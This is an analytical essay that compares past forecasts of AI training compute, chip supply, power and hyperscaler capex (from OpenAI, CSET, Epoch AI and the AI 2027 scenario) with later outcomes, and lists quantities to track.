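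Labs could have found enough chips to avoid the shortfall, but they weren't yet willing to pay for them. OpenAI put the hardware for the largest runs of 2018 at less than $10 million, while the world spent about $1 trillion a year on computer hardware. It also noted that most neural network compute went to inference, so companies could have moved existing chips to training. At the rental price Lohn and Musser used, a run of 1 million petaflop/s-days would have cost about $450 million, roughly 100 times the likely cost of GPT-3. Within two months of OpenAI's post, Carey (2018) had called the growth "astoundingly fast" in *Interpreting AI compute trends* and questioned how long it could last.

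### CSET's limits on cost and chips

Lohn and Musser argued in January 2022 that the trend would break within two or three years, if it hadn't already. Their first reason was cost. At $450 per petaflop/s-day, a training run on the trend line would cost as much as the search for the Higgs boson ($13 billion) by May 2023 and more than US GDP by June 2026. If compute per dollar doubled every two years, the cost would still pass US GDP by May 2027.

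Their limit on chip supply took a few more steps. They estimated that Nvidia sold 75 million graphics chips a year and that 37% of them, or 28 million, went to data centres. Nvidia had about 80% of that market, so all suppliers together delivered around 35 million a year. With a working life of three years, 105 million chips would be available at once. Each would do 163 trillion FLOP per second, a speed that researchers had achieved in practice on Nvidia's A100. If a single run used all of them for three years (9.5 × 10⁷ seconds), it would total

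105 million × 1.63 × 10¹⁴ × 9.5 × 10⁷ ≈ 1.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP

The trend line reaches that size in December 2025. Ten times as many chips would allow 3.3 more doublings, which would take 11 months in total, so the limit would move only to about December 2026.

The trend broke long before chips ran out. The largest known training run by December 2025 was Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or roughly 1/3,000 of the limit. Lohn and Musser correctly suspected that growth had already slowed by the time they wrote.

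Lohn and Musser's inputs were less accurate than their conclusion. At the end of 2025 the world had 12 to 16 million H100e running. At 35% utilisation, those would deliver about a quarter to a third of the speed they assumed. They had counted far too many chips, as they suspected, because they applied Nvidia's share of revenue to its unit sales. But each chip became much faster than they assumed, which offset part of the error.

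They were too pessimistic about price. An H100 at peak speed needs about 24 hours to do one petaflop/s-day, which costs about $50 at the 2024 contract price of a little over $2 an hour. That is a ninth of their figure. The comparison is rough because they used a cloud list price, but compute clearly became cheaper much faster than in their most optimistic case. Even so, the old trend was so steep that a ninefold fall in price would have kept it affordable for only 11 more months, and a large error about supply would also have barely changed when it had to end.

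Lohn and Musser also thought that data congestion between chips was arguably the main obstacle to larger models. Their example of a very large system was the 4,480 GPUs used to train Megatron-Turing NLG. OpenAI used more than 100,000 for GPT-6 Astra, so engineers have greatly raised that limit.

They defined GPT-4 as a model with 100 times as many parameters as GPT-3, or 17.5 trillion, and calculated that it would need at least 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The real GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP but reportedly had 1.8 trillion parameters. Their compute estimate was within a factor of two, but their parameter count was about ten times too high because they used the 2020 scaling laws, under which most extra compute goes into a larger model.

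For anyone forecasting chip sales, the report's most misleading conclusion was that future progress would come from efficiency "rather than massive increases in compute usage". The compute used in the largest known training run has grown about 3,000-fold since GPT-3. Growth slowed from 11.5-fold a year to four- or fivefold, but that still required a huge number of chips.

### Epoch AI's projection for 2030

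In 2024 Epoch AI projected that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, nearly 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, would be feasible by the end of the decade. It extrapolated from growth in training compute of about fourfold a year and checked the result against four possible constraints.

| Constraint | Largest run possible by 2030, in FLOP |
|---|---|
| Electricity at one campus | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
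| Electricity across several US sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays within and between chips | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

The last row exists because a model has to finish one training step before it starts the next. Chips can process more text in each step, but beyond a certain point the extra text adds little.

Epoch AI expected electricity to be the tightest of these constraints. A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would use 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 3.1 405B's, which needed 27 megawatts. Epoch AI assumed that chips would become four times as energy-efficient, that lower numerical precision would double efficiency again, and that runs would last three times as long. The run would then need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or around 6 gigawatts, instead of 5,000 times as much.

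Whether the largest training run is on schedule depends on whether "by 2030" means the start or the end of that year. The target is about 200 times GPT-6 Astra's estimated 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. To reach it by the end of 2030, the largest run would have to grow about 3.4-fold a year, which is below the long-run trend. To reach it by the start of 2030, the largest run would have to grow fivefold a year, which is at the top of that trend's range.

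The physical capacity looks likely to arrive in time. At the computing speed Lee expects by the end of 2027, Microsoft's Wisconsin site could perform about 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP in nine months, or twice as much at the lower precision that Epoch AI assumed. At that lower precision, this one site could reach about two fifths of the target three years before the deadline.

Epoch AI's central estimate of power was also cautious, at about 30 gigawatts of US data centre capacity for AI by 2030. On Dylan Patel's figures, the world will have about 47 gigawatts for AI by the end of 2026. If two thirds of that is in the United States, the country will reach Epoch AI's figure about four years early.

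But Epoch AI analysed feasibility and left out the decision to invest, so we can infer little from its analysis about what labs will choose to do. At the lower precision and 35% utilisation, a nine-month run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would occupy about 12 million H100e. A lab that gave the run 15% of its fleet, as OpenAI did for Astra, would need a fleet of 80 million H100e, which is 1.5 times what the world will have bought by the end of 2026 on the baseline path. A lab with a smaller fleet could do the run, but would have to take a much larger share of its compute away from customers and experiments.

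### A forecast about GPT-6

In September 2025, Epoch AI made a narrower forecast that OpenAI's next flagship model, which it called GPT-6, would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. The forecast was right, since the estimate of Astra's training compute is more than twice the top of the range for GPT-4.5. The size of Astra's cluster also supports this, because it could have matched Epoch AI's high estimate for GPT-4.5 in about 66 days.

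The forecast was somewhat ambiguous. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in between, and there is no good compute estimate for it, so anyone who counted it as the next flagship couldn't tell whether the forecast was right. Epoch AI also noted that "training compute" might include the compute used for a larger model whose output helps train a smaller one. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that Astra is not a modified or fine-tuned version of an earlier model, which removes one doubt about what to count.

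Epoch AI based the forecast on its expectation that the easy gains from post-training would soon run out. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how it divided Astra's compute, so the forecast may have been right for a different reason. It was also fairly easy to get right because it gave only a direction. Extrapolating the hundredfold pattern between GPT generations gave an exact figure for GPT-5, but that figure was far too high.

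### Capex in 2026

Epoch AI extended past growth to project that the five largest hyperscalers would spend $770 billion on capex in 2026. This projection is easier to check because companies report their spending every quarter. Epoch AI counted cash spending and new finance leases from each company's filings, since the companies define capex differently on their earnings calls. Stewart reported in June that first-quarter spending was $156.1 billion, compared with a projection of $155.1 billion.

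Later results suggest the full-year figure will be close too. In a quarterly count that leaves out Oracle, *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) found that the other four companies spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter and more than $515 billion in the first nine months. They expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in the whole year. *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) also gives a figure above $720 billion for the four. Oracle would need to spend only $30 billion to $50 billion for the total to reach $770 billion, though the different definitions make this a rough check.

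The simple trend did better than the companies' own plans. In January, guidance for the four companies totaled about $640 billion, and they raised it by at least $80 billion during the year. In the latest update, Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity, not because demand had weakened.

### The compute forecast behind AI 2027

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. Its compute forecast is useful here because one author, Romeo Dean, forecast both the world's total compute and the size of individual training runs.

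Dean expected the world's stock of AI compute to grow 2.25-fold a year, as the number of chips (adjusted for their area) grew 1.65-fold and each unit of chip area became 1.35 times as fast. This implied a stock of 18 million H100e at the end of 2025, 40 million at the end of 2026 and 100 million at the end of 2027. These figures are running totals of chip production, so they should be compared with chips sold.

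Chip companies had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, so Dean's forecast was 10% too low. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that world capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to November 2026. If cumulative sales grow at that rate in 2026, they will reach 52 million H100e, and Dean's forecast will have been about a quarter too low. Dean correctly named packaging and high-bandwidth memory as the bottlenecks but underestimated how much compute the industry would deliver despite them.

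The error in dollars was larger. Dean projected $600 billion of spending on AI data centres in 2026, while Epoch AI expected AI capex to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion late in the year, about 1.7 times as much. Sales of 32 million H100e, against a forecast of 25 million, would explain a factor of about 1.3. The remaining factor of 1.3 reflects a higher cost per H100e, but it is exaggerated because the $1 trillion is a late-year rate, not the total for 2026.

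Dean was also nearly right about the leading lab's fleet, forecasting an average of 1 million H100e in 2025, when OpenAI had about 900,000. But the forecast for single training runs was much too high. Dean expected the leading lab to finish a run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP by February 2026, when the largest known run was still Grok 4's, which used one-eighth as much compute. The table compares that forecast with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI trained a few months later.

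| Factor | Forecast run | GPT-6 Astra | Actual ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab's fleet | 1.62 million H100e | 1.74 million | 1.08 |
| Share of the fleet on the run | 40% | 14.5% | 0.36 |
| Duration | 8 months | 4.8 months | 0.60 |
| Utilisation | 30% | 30% (assumed) | 1.00 |
| Training compute | 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 0.23 |

The whole gap comes from how OpenAI used its chips. It had slightly more chips than forecast but used a much smaller share of them on a single run, and for less time. Some of the difference is a matter of definition, because Dean's 40% covers all the training runs in the period and OpenAI was surely training other models too. Other labs may also have done larger runs in secret.

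Dean also forecast how the leading lab would divide its compute and expected a large shift towards research in 2027. The last column of the next table gives Dylan Patel's estimate for a typical lab in 2026.

| Use | Dean, 2026 | Dean, late 2027 | Patel, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| Data generation, experiments and research agents | 30% | 63% | 50% |
| Customers | 28% | 13% | 40% |
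| Monitoring | 2% | 4% | not given |

According to Patel's figures, labs in 2026 already use much more compute for research than for training runs, as Dean expected them to in 2027. This may not be a recent shift, since OpenAI's final training runs accounted for only about 7% of its compute spending in 2024. But customers use far more compute than Dean forecast. He thought labs would delay releasing their best models in 2027 and keep more of their chips for research. It is too early to rule that out, but inference took a much larger share of OpenAI's compute spending in 2025, a year in which Dean had expected inference's share to fall slightly.

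Dean called the estimates of world compute "uncertain but informed" and the division of compute within a lab "a best guess", and the results so far fit both descriptions well.

### Totals and single runs

Forecasts of total compute have been more accurate than forecasts of single training runs. Dean's forecasts are the fairest comparison, because Dean made both at the same time with the same information. They were off by 10% to 25% for the world's stock of compute and by a factor of eight for the largest known training run.

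Total compute should be easier to forecast than the compute used in a single training run. Much of next year's total is already under contract, and one lab's change of plan has little effect on it because other companies can take the chips. A single run depends on a few people's decisions about one model, and a new training method can change those decisions within months.

Total compute is also easier to check. Epoch AI once projected that about 30 notable models would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027. Grok-3, Grok 4 and GPT-6 Astra clearly passed that threshold, but labs now disclose so little that nobody can make a complete count. The projection covers only models with enough public information for an estimate, so the count could fall short simply because labs withhold information.

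Recent forecasts of totals have mostly been too low, including Dean's projection of the stock of compute, the hyperscalers' guidance and Epoch AI's estimate of US power. Raising every new forecast to correct for this would be a mistake, because these all come from a boom. In a downturn, the same methods could easily produce forecasts that are too high, since past orders and rising trends would hide the fall in demand for a while.

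### Quantities to track

| Quantity | Source | What it helps to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscaler capex | Company filings, Epoch AI's common measure, Fitzgerald's quarterly count | Whether the largest buyers are still increasing their spending |
| AI compute sold | Epoch AI's chip sales data, Nvidia's and Broadcom's results | Growth of the world's stock |
| Compute in working data centres | Epoch AI's Frontier AI Data Centers database | Whether large sites are opening on time |
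| Chip ownership | Epoch AI's AI Chip Owners dataset | Which companies are buying |
| Labs' fleets | Epoch AI's AI Chip Users explorer | Whether labs are growing faster than the world |
| Labs' compute spending | Anthropic's quarterly reports, press reports on OpenAI | Whether revenue is keeping up with costs |
| Largest training runs | Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP | Whether runs are growing in step with fleets |
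| Rental price of an H100 | Cloud companies' contract prices | Whether demand or supply is holding sales down |

The baseline forecast is that companies will have sold a total of 137 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2027, which anyone can check against Epoch AI's chip sales data. If the total is only 110 million and rental prices have risen, the likely cause is a shortage of chips or power. If the total is that low but rental prices have fallen sharply, buyers probably wanted less compute than the baseline assumed.
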